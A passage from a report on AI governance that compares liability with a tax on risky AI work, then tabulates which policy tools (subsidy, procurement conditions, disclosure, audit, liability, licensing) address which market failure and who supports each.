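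Others would start with liability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for it over a tax on risky AI work, because courts can often trace a harm to a particular system and its developer, but it is hard to measure how much one laboratory's decision adds to the total risk.

The table matches each kind of rule to the failure it addresses.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Who supports it |
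|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Rivals can use published research for free, so companies do too little of it | AE Studio, Hammond, AI Frontiers |
| Contract condition | Government buyers pay for capability and neglect alignment | Rosenblatt and Berg, CNAS, AI Frontiers |
| Disclosure | Buyers and officials can't see a developer's precautions or its accidents | Ball, Hammond, Amodei |
| Audit | Developers overrate their own safety or don't follow their own policies | Ball, Amodei, OpenAI, Obernolte and Trahan |
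| Liability | Outsiders bear the cost of harm that the developer could have prevented | Institute for Law & AI, Friedman; Ramakrishnan, alongside government oversight; Ball, except for misuse of certified developers' models |
| Licensing | A developer under pressure releases a model that is too dangerous, and no payment afterwards can undo the harm | Amodei, with legal limits; the Trump administration in practice, though its order disclaims it; Ball and OpenAI are opposed |
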